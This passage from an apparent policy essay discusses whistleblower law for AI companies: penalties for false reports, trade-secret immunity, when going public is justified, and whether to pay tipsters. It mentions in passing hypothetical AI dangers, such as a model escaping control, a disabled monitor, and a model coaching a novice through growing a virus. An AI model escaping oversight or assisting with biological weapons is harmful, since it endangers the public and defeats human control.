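| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, applicants and helpers | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Cannot remove the directive's rights | Interim relief and compensation under national law | In force; covers the AI Act since August 2026 |

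Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. If only one of these proposals can pass, the defense amendment would do the most for emergency reports, because it covers both contractors and dangers that involve no violation of law.

### False reports and leaked secrets

Employers worry that strong whistleblower laws will protect people who lie. A competitor could pay someone to report an escape that never happened, or an employee who expects to be fired could invent a danger to make the firing look like retaliation. But someone who deliberately lies loses legal protection, and anyone who knowingly lies to a federal agency about something important can face up to five years in prison. The EU directive also requires member states to punish people who knowingly report false information.

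A rule against false reports must punish only people who knowingly lie. Suppose a worker is 70% sure that a monitor was off. If every false report were punished, speaking up would carry a 30% chance of punishment, and most people would keep quiet. If only deliberate lies are punished, the worker is in danger only if an official mistakes an honest error for a lie. To keep that risk small, a regulator could let reporters say how sure they are, correct a statement without penalty, and separate what they saw from what they concluded. It should prosecute only when it has evidence that the reporter lied deliberately, such as a forged log. A company that arranges a false report about a competitor deserves a heavier penalty than the employee who sends it, because the company stands to gain more.

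Honest reporters can also do damage by revealing too much. Model designs are valuable, and a transcript of a model coaching a novice through growing a virus could be dangerous in itself. Federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only when the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. An employee who reports a danger when the company has broken no law might not qualify. Congress could extend the immunity to reports of serious danger.

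The immunity doesn't cover a post on social media, and it probably shouldn't. The biologist can tell an agency that the transcript exists, where it is and who could judge it, and let someone with secure equipment collect it. Employees will accept this only if the agency answers. If officials leave a report in an inbox for months, as the FDA did with the complaint about Abbott, the case for going to a newspaper is much stronger. The EU directive can protect people who go public after officials fail to act in time, or when the public is in imminent danger.

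### Whether to pay for reports

Since 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. It received about 3,000 tips in fiscal year 2012 and nearly 25,000 in 2024. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips, so the increase is weaker evidence that money attracts reports than it first appears. An AI regulator with a dozen inspectors would need a quick way to set aside tips from such senders.

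Better evidence comes from lawsuits over fraud against the federal government. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), the accounting researchers Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos used court decisions that made rewards more or less attractive in different parts of the country. Larger incentives led to more lawsuits. The government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlements, which suggests the extra cases were not mostly worthless. These results agree with what Dyck and colleagues found in healthcare.

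Protection without payment can also attract weak claims. In a laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (*Whistleblower Protection*, 2020), easily available protection produced more truthful reports but also more false ones. Participants playing the prosecutor then gave reports less weight, which made wrongdoing harder to deter. Participants risked a few dollars rather than a career, so the size of the effect may differ outside the laboratory, but a regulator should expect some of the same problem.

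Copying the securities whistleblower program would not work well for AI. SB 53's largest penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% reward for exposing one would be at most $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. Such a program would also pay nothing for a warning that prevented an accident but led to no fine, even though regulators want those reports most.

A fund could instead replace the pay and shares that a reporter loses, and add a fixed sum if investigators confirm the main claim. It should pay the same whether or not the government issued an emergency order, so that nobody earns more by making a danger sound more urgent. The network engineer would then get the same money for reporting three unexplained uploads as for reporting an escaped model, and would have no financial reason to describe the uploads as an escape.
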